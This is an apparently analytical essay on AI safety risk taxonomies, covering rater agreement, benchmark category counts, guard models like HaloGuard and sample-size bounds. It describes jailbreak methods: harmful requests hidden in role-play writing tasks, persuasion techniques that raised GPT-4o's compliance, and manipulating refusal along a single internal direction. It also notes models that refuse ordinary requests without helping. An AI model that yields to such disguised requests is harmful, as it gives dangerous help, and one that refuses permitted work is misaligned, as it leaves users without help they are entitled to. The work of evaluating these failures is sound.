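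Observed agreement is 0.80, expected agreement is 0.34 and kappa is 0.70. Merging phishing and impersonation removes no disagreements, so observed agreement stays at 0.80. Expected agreement rises to 0.58, because raters with only two categories agree more often by chance, and kappa falls to 0.52. AC1 supports the same conclusions, since merging raises it from 0.41 to 0.84 in the first table and lowers it from 0.70 to 0.66 in the second.

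Merging two categories therefore raises kappa only if raters confuse them with each other often enough that the pair's share of actual disagreements is larger than its share of the disagreements expected by chance. In the first table, confusion between phishing and impersonation accounts for 30 of the 40 actual disagreements (75%) but only 28 of the 65.5 expected by chance (43%), so merging them would raise kappa. In the second table, it accounts for none of the actual disagreements, so merging them would not.

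To apply this rule, a tester needs the full table showing which categories each rater confused. An overall kappa of 0.39 does not show which boundary causes the most disagreement, and merging phishing with hacking in the first table would remove only 10 of the 40 disagreements. A higher kappa is also not always better, because a taxonomy with a single category called "harm" would produce perfect agreement but no information.

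### More categories or more training

The broadest evidence on how the number of categories affects agreement between raters comes from linguistics. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies. Their raters chose the right sense of an ambiguous word, marked the rhythm and intonation of speech, or wrote down its sounds. Agreement averaged 81% and ranged from 13% to 100%.

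Agreement between annotators tended to be lower when there were more categories, but the paper gives two different sizes for this effect. The results table lists a standardised coefficient of −0.09 for the number of categories, based on 334 agreement figures, and −0.28 for the number of annotators. The text swaps these coefficients. The text is probably right, because its results for the number of annotators in the three fields are based on 114, 138 and 82 agreement figures, which add up to the 334 that the table lists for categories. The separate coefficients for the number of categories in each field, from −0.21 to −0.29, are also closer to −0.28. A coefficient of −0.28 means that the number of categories accounts for about 8% of the variation in agreement, against less than 1% for −0.09.

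Some of that 8% comes from arithmetic, because Bayerl and Paul analysed raw percentage agreement, which merging categories can never lower, as the tables for Ana and Ben show. They acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from the greater difficulty of choosing among many similar options.

Training seems to matter at least as much. Trained annotators averaged 81% agreement, compared with 70% for untrained ones. Intensive training was associated with 86% agreement and light training with 75%. These comparisons use few studies, since only about a third of the 96 reported whether annotators were trained, and teams that train annotators may also write better instructions. Still, an evaluator considering cutting a taxonomy in half to improve agreement should probably try a few days of training first.

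It is uncertain how far this applies to AI safety, because marking the rhythm of a sentence requires a trained ear but no opinion about whether something is wrong.

### Six definitions of the same category

Raters can also disagree because a category's definition leaves too much open to interpretation. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested this at the technology company Cisco with three categories: nonviolent crime, harassment and hate speech. They collected six definitions of each. Four came from the published taxonomies of OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, AILuminate, and the safety dataset AEGIS. The other two were Cisco's own: a one-paragraph definition and a detailed document that they call a constitution.

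They then had the language model GPT-5.4 apply every definition to the same 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Since the model was always the same, differences in its labels came mostly from the definitions. To compare raters, they gave the long definitions to human annotators and to three models from different companies, and counted how often three raters were not unanimous on whether the user intended harm. All figures are per 1,000 conversations.

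| Category | Disagreement between definitions | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 209 to 587 | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | In between | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 3 to 20 | 23 | 14 |

The broadest category was the least reliable in every column because its definitions differ so much. OpenAI's definition covers advice on how to commit "illicit acts" but excludes violence. The passages that Berlin and Swanda took from AEGIS include kidnapping, which is violent, and help with obtaining tobacco or alcohol, which adults can usually buy legally. Definitions of hate speech are much more alike, because nearly all refer to attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability.

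Raw disagreement rates make rare categories look reliable. HarmBench has no hate-speech category, so most of its prompts were easy to label "no", and raters could agree on nearly all of them even if they often disagreed about the few difficult ones. Kappa would have helped to show whether disagreement was low because the category was clear or because it was rare, but Berlin and Swanda report only raw rates.

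Much of the disagreement over nonviolent crime may also come from whether piracy counts as a crime. About 100 of the prompts concerned piracy, such as how to download a copyrighted film for free. The long definition lists piracy as a nonviolent crime, but three of the four human annotators did not flag these prompts, apparently because they did not think of piracy as a real crime. People disagreed on 118 of the 392 conversations, which gives the rate of 301 per 1,000. If 100 of those 118 were about piracy, people disagreed on only 18 of the other 292, or 62 per 1,000.

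In that case a separate category for piracy would probably have improved agreement. Raters can easily recognise a request for a free copy of a film, and they would no longer have to decide whether it is criminal. AILuminate already has a separate hazard for intellectual property.

Three categories are too few to establish that broad ones are generally less reliable, especially since these three also differ in subject. But they do show that making a category broad doesn't guarantee reliability. Merging categories removes the boundaries between them, but raters still have to decide what falls outside the merged category. Nonviolent crime, for example, borders on violence, weapons, hacking, copyright infringement and legal but unpleasant behaviour, and raters need to know where each of those begins.

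### What a 300-line definition changes

The long definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour such as threats or sustained abuse. It also lists exclusions, explains where neighbouring categories begin and gives worked examples. A request for a convincing bomb threat with no identifiable target does not count as harassment. A request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs does count, but the four human annotators split evenly on it. The two who said no may have considered it hate speech instead.

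Berlin and Swanda found that when an item fit more than one category, annotators often picked one and answered "no" to its neighbours, even though the instructions asked for a separate yes or no in each category. The models considered each category on its own. Human raters could do the same if testers showed them one category at a time, though labelling 1,000 conversations for 12 categories would then take 12,000 judgements.

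Berlin and Swanda used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to measure the effect of definition length. Several models labelled each conversation twice, once with Cisco's one-paragraph definition and once with the long one. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about the user's intent, first with the short definition and then with the long one.

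| Category | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1 → 1.0 | 11.5 → 0.7 | 40.4 → 5.9 |
| Nonviolent crime | 10.1 → 1.6 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 19.2 → 5.1 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 → 0.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 | 5.6 → 2.2 |

The largest improvement was by a factor of 57, for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. Under the short definition, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed on 24 in every 1,000 conversations, which is serious because the study assumes in its weighting that only about 9 in 1,000 contain harassment. Harassment was also harder than nonviolent crime here, the reverse of the HarmBench result. A category's reliability depends on the material as well as the definition, so testers should measure it on the kind of conversations the test will use.

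The factor of 57 probably overstates how much better the models became at recognising harassment. The long definition excludes fiction without a real target and insults aimed at the AI, and it requires every element to be unambiguously present before a conversation is flagged. This leaves fewer flagged conversations for raters to disagree about, with as few as 16 positive cases of harassment in some comparisons. Berlin and Swanda did not test which parts of the document helped, so a page of well-chosen exclusions might work nearly as well as 300 lines.

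Long definitions do not suit every rater. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's commercial models in the study, usually flagged too much, reacting to harmful words and ignoring the exclusions that followed. People also struggle with long definitions, because few can keep hundreds of lines in mind while they work. Cisco has not published the documents because they contain examples of harmful conversations. Outsiders therefore cannot reuse them or check the rulings in them.

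The documents also give each category two labels, a distinction that many taxonomies leave out. One label records whether the user tried to cause harm, and the other records whether harmful material appeared in the conversation. If someone asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the user intended harassment but the conversation contains no harmful material. Raters with a single "harassment" label would have to guess whether the tester wanted them to judge intent or content. The second label removes this source of disagreement but doubles the number of judgements.

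### Incidents that nobody wrote to fit a category

People usually write test prompts with a category in mind, which makes them easier to classify than reports of real incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed children. Two coders classified each incident by the type of harm and by the failure most directly involved.

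The researchers measured agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents, before the coders discussed their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the harm categories and 0.67 for the types of failure, so both support only tentative conclusions. The lowest figure, a kappa of 0.58, was for a yes-or-no flag for incidents where the reports did not confirm that the harm had fully occurred. Even a yes-or-no question can be hard if it asks raters to judge something that a news report leaves out.

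The coders had the most trouble distinguishing violations of contextual norms (using a system where it does not belong) from failures to comply with regulations, and improper use from malicious use. The first pair is important because it covers 625 of the 1,331 incidents. Each pair belongs to a single larger family, deployment failures for the first and misuse for the second, so reporting only the families would probably raise alpha, as merging did in Ana and Ben's first table. But a regulator might respond very differently to a company that broke the law than to one that put a legal product in the wrong setting. Jiao and colleagues could report the families as firmer findings and keep the narrower labels as provisional.

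Raters need a written rule for some decisions, however many categories a taxonomy has. In one incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed a student. The researchers coded this as harm to the student's autonomy because nobody was physically injured. Another rater could reasonably have chosen physical harm, since armed police had responded.

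Raters can still disagree when a question is narrow. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed categories with precise questions that specify who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event counts and over what period. Human raters judged whether incidents matched two of these questions, one about injuries or damage involving autonomous vehicles and the other about chatbots. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots.

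For vehicles, people agreed fairly well on whether the right subject was involved (0.67) and whether the right event had occurred (0.80), but less well on whether both were true. An incident has to pass both checks, so disagreement about either can change the result. Taxonomies that combine facets can have the same problem. In ATBench, human annotators matched the labels for each facet at least two thirds of the time, but if their mismatches are independent, they would match all three labels on only 48% of records. Testers should report agreement for combined labels as well as for each facet.

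The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications that use language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) checked the list against 6,639 incidents. Three language models had sorted the incidents into 20 candidate categories. Lambros and Wilson measured precision, the share of incidents filed under a category that really belong there.

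Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. It was only 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that some systems use to look up documents. The models often confused those weaknesses with data or model poisoning. Precision was also low, at 31%, for the exposure of hidden instructions, partly because attackers often expose a system's instructions to write a better prompt injection.

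Labels for narrow categories are more likely to be wrong, even when the definitions are clear. Suppose a classifier finds every true case but also wrongly includes 2% of the other incidents. If half of all incidents belong to the category, precision (the share of labeled incidents that truly belong) is 98%. If only 1% belong, precision falls to 34%, because the false alarms outnumber the true cases.

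Three of the OWASP categories overlap so much that Lambros and Wilson doubt people or models can reliably separate them. Misinformation is defined by its content, weaponised abuse by the attacker's purpose, and cross-modal bypass by the use of images, video or audio. A deepfake video that spreads a political lie fits all three, so more training would not help a rater choose between them.

MIT's AI Risk Repository has no agreement figures of this kind, because a single reviewer coded its risks.

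### Fixing a boundary that raters confuse

How to fix a category depends on why raters disagree about it, so a tester should have at least two people label a trial batch independently and then read the cases they labelled differently. If raters cannot tell two categories apart and nobody would respond to them differently, the tester should merge them. AIR 2024's categories for shaming and humiliation are likely candidates for merging.

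If the difference matters, the definition needs a rule that decides the disputed cases. "Code as physical harm only if someone is injured" would settle the Baltimore student case. The piracy prompts show that raters may not follow a written rule that contradicts what they already believe, so the tester should also include such cases in training and check whether raters follow the rule.

When several labels apply to an incident, as with the deepfake video, raters should be able to use all of them. Making them choose one creates disagreement about which label matters most, even among raters who understand the incident the same way. If raters often use the same labels together, the taxonomy may be sorting incidents by more than one criterion, and separate facets, one for each criterion, would record their answers more clearly.

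After any of these repairs, the tester should measure agreement again on new items. Raters who have just discussed 50 difficult cases will agree about those 50, but they may still disagree about new ones.

### When language models agree with each other

Language models now do much of this labelling, and they often agree with each other more than people do. In the Cisco study, three models disagreed on labels for nonviolent crime less than a third as often as three people did. The models may have followed the definition more closely, or they may have made the same mistakes.

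We cannot tell these explanations apart by measuring agreement alone. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three agree on 73% of items and are all wrong on only 0.1%. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every item and are all wrong on 10%. The models with perfect agreement are no more accurate, and their mistakes are much harder to find.

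Berlin and Swanda reduce this risk by comparing models from different companies, but they acknowledge that models of the same generation may still share biases. A shared definition can also lead models to agree with each other but disagree with people. Cisco's original definition of harassment excluded political criticism of public figures. Under it, the automated labels missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that people considered harassment. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests for defamatory material about named politicians, and all four human annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Later revisions reduced the share of missed cases to 48%.

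Models can also tend towards one answer regardless of the case. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 120 pairings of a risk and an AI application in which the risk was meant to be irrelevant. The model classified the risk as applicable in 32 pairings when the statement it was given said that the risk applied, and in 55 when the statement said that it did *not* apply. Two models with the same tendency would often agree, so asking the question both ways is a useful check.

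Guard models disagree more than their overall flagging rates suggest. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three of them on the same chatbot responses. Llama Guard flagged 14% as unsafe, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and the differences were much larger in some subcategories.

| Subcategory | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
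|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All responses | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checks responses against four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None is specifically about fraud, which probably explains why it flagged almost none of the fraud responses. A tester who used only ShieldGemma could conclude that a chatbot never helps with fraud, even though ShieldGemma barely checks for it. Fine categories show this gap and overall rates hide it, so fine categories are useful even if the final report uses broad ones.

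Comparing models with human raters is the obvious way to check their accuracy, but the results so far are mixed. In the study by Mengesha and colleagues, a language model agreed with human raters about which incidents matched the full question slightly more than the humans agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots. It agreed with them less than they agreed with each other on some parts of the questions, such as whether the right kind of event had occurred in the vehicle incidents (0.51, against 0.80 between humans). With only three or four human raters, one model and one run, these differences could easily be due to chance.

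The OWASP study is less encouraging. One reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents without seeing the models' answers and disagreed with the models' consensus on 75% of them. The sample included incidents on which the models had disagreed with each other, so the rate for all incidents may be lower. After seeing the models' answers, the reviewer overruled them on 553 incidents, or 46%, so at least about 350 labels changed to match the models'. The reviewer may have learned from the models' answers or simply deferred to them, and without a second reviewer it is impossible to tell which.

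People who check models' labels should record their own answers before seeing the models' labels, and at least two people should label each item. Their sample should also include items on which all the models agreed, because a mistake that all the models make will not show up as a disagreement.

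## Building test sets: what finer categories reveal

Even when raters can tell two categories apart, testing them separately is only worthwhile if models behave differently on them. Published benchmarks offer some evidence about whether models do, because they cover similar subjects with anywhere from 7 to 314 categories.

### Five benchmarks compared

*HarmBench* (2024), which supplied the conversations for the Cisco study, sorts harmful requests into seven subjects, including one called "General Harm". *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) replaces vague headings such as "illegal activities" with narrower ones such as fraud and animal-related crimes. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagSafe, the newest of the five benchmarks, which has prompts in Chinese and English.

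| Benchmark | Lowest-level categories | Items | Items per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7 | 510 | 73 on average |
| AILuminate 1.0 (grading set) | 12 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 440 | 10 |
| DiagSafe | 84 | 3,489 | 42 on average |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314 | 5,694 | 18 on average |

The number of items has not kept up with the number of categories. AIR-Bench has 45 times as many categories as HarmBench but only 11 times as many items. Its 18 items per category typically cover only about six ideas, because it has five to ten basic prompts for each category and repeats each one in an uncommon dialect and again with an appeal to authority. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts, if sorted into AIR-Bench's 314 categories, would average about 38 per category.

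A list of fine categories can be useful before anyone runs a model, because it shows which risks have few prompts in existing tests. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the prompts from ten earlier datasets into their 44 categories, and found about a third as many prompts on self-harm as on fraud. They then wrote new prompts until every category had ten.

*AIR-Bench 2024* compares three earlier benchmarks with the 45 third-level headings of its taxonomy. HarmBench covered 12 of them, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight public datasets, covered 32. These counts depend on AIR-Bench's own list of headings, but none of the three benchmarks covered automated decision-making, which regulators in the EU, the US and China all mention. AIR-Bench has prompts for it. One gives a bank customer's financial details and asks the model to decide whether to approve a $50,000 loan. Most of the models tested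 made such decisions without a warning about relying on them.

### Variation under one heading

The AIR-Bench and SORRY-Bench scores are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. They are still useful for checking whether a broad category can hide large differences among the finer categories within it.

AIR-Bench tested 22 models, which refused requests for hate speech more consistently than any other kind of request. The models mostly refused to write hate speech about people's age, but many often complied when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information. In the self-injury category, they refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders.

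AILuminate puts cutting, suicide and disordered eating in one hazard category, so its grade could hide a weakness on cutting. The result for occupation is harder to interpret because AILuminate's rules allow a response that demeans people for their profession, so an answer that fails AIR-Bench's category could be acceptable under AILuminate. A single score for hate speech would mix possible safety failures with disagreements about what a chatbot should refuse.

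In SORRY-Bench, GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult subjects but refused all ten requests to write sexually explicit content. OpenAI's guidelines at the time allowed discussion of adult subjects and prohibited erotica. With a single category for sexual content, GPT-4o would have received a middling score and looked unreliable, even though it was following OpenAI's policy closely.

Because these categories are small, a pattern across many models is more convincing than one model's score on ten prompts. But all the models answered the same prompts. If the prompts about cutting happened to be milder than those about suicide, every model would seem weaker on cutting, and only new prompts could rule that out.

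### Do models with similar totals fail in different places?

In SORRY-Bench, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash both complied with fewer than 10% of requests. Claude refused almost everything that involved hate speech or crime. Gemini refused every request for legal, medical and other advice that a model may not be qualified to give, and was the only one of 56 models to refuse every request for legal advice. Someone choosing between the two for a legal help desk would need to know this and could not learn it from the totals.

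HarmBench shows how averages can hide such differences. It tested 33 models against 18 methods of getting past their defences. Averaged over all the models, the attacks succeeded about equally often in each of the seven subjects. Individual models differed substantially, but in an average one model's weakness on cybercrime, for example, can cancel out another's strength.

More recently, in DiagSafe, Li and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models without the extra filters a company might add to a product. Three of them, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, gave unsafe answers to between 18.6% and 20.9% of all prompts. On suicide and self-harm, DeepSeek's rate was 20.1% and Kimi's was 13.0%. On radiological and nuclear weapons, the rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. The three models were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on crime and violence as a whole, but 8.3 points apart on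 animal welfare, one of its subcategories.

Chance alone could produce gaps this large. DiagSafe has 34 categories at its middle level, with about 100 prompts each on average. If the three models had the same true failure rate of 20% in every category and failed independently, the widest of the 34 gaps would still typically be about 15 points. The gap for radiological and nuclear weapons is 14.4 points. At the top level, which has 11 categories, the widest gap would typically be about 7 points by chance, roughly the size of the gap for suicide and self-harm.

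This calculation is rough because the models answered the same prompts, which makes chance gaps smaller, and the categories differ in size, which makes some of those gaps larger. Some of the differences may well be real, but Li and colleagues would need a second set of prompts to show which ones. For now, the contrast between Claude and Gemini on legal advice is better evidence that models with similar totals can have different weaknesses, even though those models are older.

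### Wording and language

Some of the largest differences depend mainly on how a request is presented rather than on its subject. DiagSafe has a base set of direct requests and standard tricks, and an attack set that hides the same harmful aims inside elaborate writing tasks. One attack prompt asks the model to play a "warm man" who humorously answers a woman's questions about cream-gas canisters, including how they are made and what inhaling the gas feels like. Every model had a higher unsafe rate on the attack set, between 1.9 and 8.4 times its rate on the base set. Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers to more than 40% of the attack prompts.

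Older results support this. SORRY-Bench found that five persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic or expert authority, raised GPT-4o's compliance from 30% to between 82% and 95%. In HarmBench, attacks succeeded considerably more often when the request included detailed context, such as a profile of the voter a misleading email was meant to persuade.

Language can matter too. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages. This measure is strict, because one different label counts as a disagreement. If each label independently had a 90% chance of matching, all 12 would match only about 28% of the time. GPT-4o's labels also agreed only moderately well with those of human raters (kappa 0.64).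 Even so, 12.8% is low, and if testers averaged the scores for the benchmark's nine subject categories over all the languages, they would not see these differences between languages.

To find these failures, a tester needs to treat wording and language as facets that apply to every subject, because dividing subjects more finely would not find them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related criticism of AIR-Bench, which tests all 314 categories with single messages to a model in isolation. A tester with money for 1,000 more prompts would probably find more failures by varying the wording and language of existing categories than by adding new ones.

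### Fine categories as a plan for writing prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also argues for splitting categories, but on the grounds that fine categories help people write better prompts, even if nobody reports results at that level. HaloGuard, a guard model from Astroware AI, checks users' prompts before a chatbot answers them. Its developers had language models generate most of its training data, about 1.26 million prompts, from 46 written policies. Of these, 29 describe harmful requests and the harmless ones closest to them, and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as cooking or programming. The developers divided the policies into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories.

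A language model told only to "write prompts about violence" tends to repeat a few typical requests. If the instruction lists arson, and under arson the choice of an accelerant, the model has to write about each. The data is therefore guaranteed to cover only the parts of a harm that are listed as subcategories.

Narrow categories also make it easier to write harmless counterparts. The harmless version of "violence" is hard to define, but the harmless version of choosing an accelerant could be a fire investigator asking how to detect one. Both prompts may contain words such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", so a guard model trained on both cannot simply flag those words. The developers required a counterpart for every harmful subcategory, and 48% of the training prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

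HarmBench takes the opposite approach and excludes requests that many people might make for good reasons, such as writing an encryption function, which both security engineers and extortionists need. This makes each failure clearer, but a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. DiagSafe found signs of this problem in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave few unsafe answers but scored below 1.5 out of 3 for usefulness in most categories, partly because it often refused without offering any help. Paired prompts, one harmful and one harmless, would show whether a chatbot can tell the two apart.

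HaloGuard's developers used facets, rather than more subcategories, to vary how directly a user asks, how much detail the user wants, and the format of the answer. Each facet has three options, so one subcategory can produce 27 kinds of prompt. The developers also grouped the 2,940 subcategories into 75 labels for the model to use, and the public test results count only "safe" or "unsafe". This makes a fine taxonomy easier to use, because no rater has to choose among thousands of labels.

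### HaloGuard's results

HaloGuard comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the model flags. A perfect score is 100. The last column gives the best score among the eight other guard models tested, which is not from the same model in every row.

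| Test | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 |
| **Average** | **90.9** | **92.1** | **87.0** |

These are strong results for such small models, since the best average among the other models belongs to one with 7 billion parameters. The smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. For the larger one, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the corresponding rates as 4.7% and 7.7% in one table but 3.5% and 9.6% in another, so it is unclear whether the larger model mainly reduces missed harms or false alarms.

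The developers also reviewed 1,420 errors and decided that 731 were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. One benchmark, for example, had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting these labels reduces the smaller model's rate of missed harms from 9.5% to 3.1%. Many of the corrections may be right, but the developers judged the prompts by HaloGuard's own policies. Where a benchmark had a stricter policy, they would have counted the difference as the benchmark's mistake.

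HaloGuard does much worse in some languages than in others, although its training data covers 46 languages. In a multilingual evaluation, its smaller model wrongly flagged 69% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones. The developers attribute this mainly to scarce safety data in those languages.

### Did the number of categories make the difference?

HaloGuard's results do not show whether finer categories caused the improvement, because its developers never trained a version with fewer categories for comparison. They also added harmless counterparts, translations and more than 60 ways of disguising a request, any of which could explain it.

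The style of the training prompts could also explain some of HaloGuard's lead. The developers modelled many of the prompts on real examples, including some from the training portions of WildGuard and ToxicChat. Apart from the larger version's lead on OpenAI Moderation, HaloGuard's largest leads over the best other model are on the test portions of those two datasets. The developers kept the test prompts out of the training data, but familiarity with their style could have helped HaloGuard regardless of how many subcategories the developers used.

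Li and colleagues' test of automatic judges comes closest to a controlled comparison. Three language models judged the same 236 responses with three sets of instructions: a general safety prompt, a detailed definition of the relevant category, and a checklist written for the particular prompt. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human raters.

| Judge | General prompt | Category definition | Prompt checklist |
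|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.7% | 90.3% |

The 84 category definitions made almost no difference. For Hy3, the change was one response out of 236. The checklists helped all three judges, perhaps because they describe, for each prompt, what a harmful answer would contain and which answers are acceptable. Hy3 wrote the checklists, which may have given it an advantage, but the other two judges improved without having written them.

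AIR-Bench's results seem to suggest the opposite. Its judge, GPT-4o, received separate instructions for each category and reached a kappa of 0.86 with human raters, compared with 0.69 for a single set of instructions in an earlier study. Because the two figures come from different studies, the instructions may not be the only difference. DiagSafe's comparison is better controlled, but it concerns how much detail a judge needs, not how many categories a test should have.

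### Shared features inside models

Fine categories could be redundant if a model handles many harms the same way internally. A failure on phishing would then predict a failure on romance scams, and testing both would mostly repeat one measurement.

Some evidence suggests a shared mechanism. *DriveSafe* (2026), a taxonomy for AI driving assistants, cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal lies in a "one-dimensional subspace". As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. In this finding, whether the model refuses depends largely on where the point lies along a single line, so researchers can manipulate refusal directly by moving the point along it.

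A model may use one mechanism to refuse all harmful requests but separate mechanisms to recognise different kinds of harm. Disabling the refusal mechanism would then affect every category, while a failure to recognise one kind of harm would affect only that category, and tests of other categories would not find it. GPT-4o's different treatment of adult advice and explicit content is consistent with this, since the model could refuse one and answer the other even if every refusal used the same mechanism.

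Categories with similar labels are not necessarily redundant. *PsychoSafe* (2026) took the finest available labels from 16 benchmarks, which together contain 54,109 prompts, and merged related ones because the benchmarks' taxonomies overlapped. This is a sensible way to remove duplicates, but models can treat closely related categories differently. The models in AIR-Bench, for example, refused cutting and suicide prompts at different rates. Testers should decide whether to merge two categories based on whether models treat them alike, which they can check without looking inside a model. If the scores for two categories rise and fall together across many models, testing one of them may be enough.

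It also matters whether safety training on one harm carries over to others. In January 2024, OpenAI removed military uses from the risks named in its usage policy, and the newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of AIR-Bench's requests in that category. The average refusal rate across the categories in OpenAI's policies also fell, from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest. Relaxing one category may have weakened refusals in others, or OpenAI may have deliberately relaxed them all, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

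The effects of training carry over to new prompts, but they don't necessarily follow the categories of a risk taxonomy. An early version of HaloGuard had too little training in other languages and missed many harmful prompts when they were translated. Its developers then added translations of harmful prompts only, and the model learned to treat unfamiliar scripts as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

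### What a controlled test would look like

As a first step, a researcher could test whether a benchmark's categories reveal anything about a model without writing new prompts. The researcher would take the model's graded answers and shuffle their category labels thousands of times. If scores vary no more across the real categories than across the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the categories reveal anything about that model. Reworded versions of the same prompt are not independent, so the researcher should keep them together while shuffling. AIR-Bench's prompts, responses and grades are all public, so anyone could run this test on them.

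Testing whether fine categories help people *write* better prompts takes more work. Suppose a researcher has a language model write 1,000 prompts about fraud in each of four ways:

- **One heading:** the model is told only to write about fraud.
- **Five categories:** it writes 200 prompts for each.
- **Fifty categories:** it writes 20 prompts for each.
- **Fifty unnamed batches:** it writes 20 prompts at a time about fraud, with no further categories.

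The unnamed batches are needed because writing in small batches might itself produce more variety. The researcher would then collect several hundred real fraud cases from people who had not seen the lists, and count how many cases had a close match in each set of prompts. Running several models on all four sets would show which set produced the most failures that reappeared with new prompts.

For a guard model like HaloGuard, the researcher would also need to separate the effect of the subcategories from that of the harmless counterparts. That requires training four versions, using either 46 policies or 2,940 subcategories, each with and without the counterparts. All four should start from the same model and use the same amount of data in the same languages. If the counterparts helped just as much with 46 policies, the developers could have avoided most of the work of writing subcategories.

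Leaving a subcategory out of the training data would show whether safety training carries over to it. If a guard model trained without romance scams caught as many of them as one trained with them, the subcategory would be unnecessary for training. Researchers would still need to include romance scams in the test set to make that comparison.

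## Deciding how many tests each category needs and how to combine scores

On a fixed budget, splitting categories leaves fewer prompts for each one, while merging them can hide a weakness in an average. Testers can calculate both effects before writing any prompts. Statistical methods can reduce them, but each method relies on assumptions that risk categories do not always meet.

### How much a clean result rules out

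A chatbot that gives no unsafe answers when tested in a category may still fail occasionally on similar prompts that the test didn't include. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with an upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with the result. A common formula, the Wilson interval, puts the 95% upper bound after *n* answers with no failures at 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84).

| Clean answers | Benchmark with about this many per category | 95% upper bound |
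|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | AILuminate | 0.4% |
| 73 | HarmBench | 5% |
| 42 | DiagSafe | 8% |
| 18 | AIR-Bench | 18% |
| 10 | SORRY-Bench | 28% |

A perfect score on ten prompts is therefore consistent with a chatbot that fails more than a quarter of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how many clean answers a tester needs. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is 0.99^*n*, which drops below 5% at 299. A tester who wants to rule out a 1% failure rate in every category needs 3,588 prompts for 12 categories and about 93,900 for 314. (The Wilson bound after 299 clean answers is slightly higher, at 1.3%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.)

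Comparing two models takes even more prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts per model. Doing this for each of 314 categories would take more than a million prompts per model.

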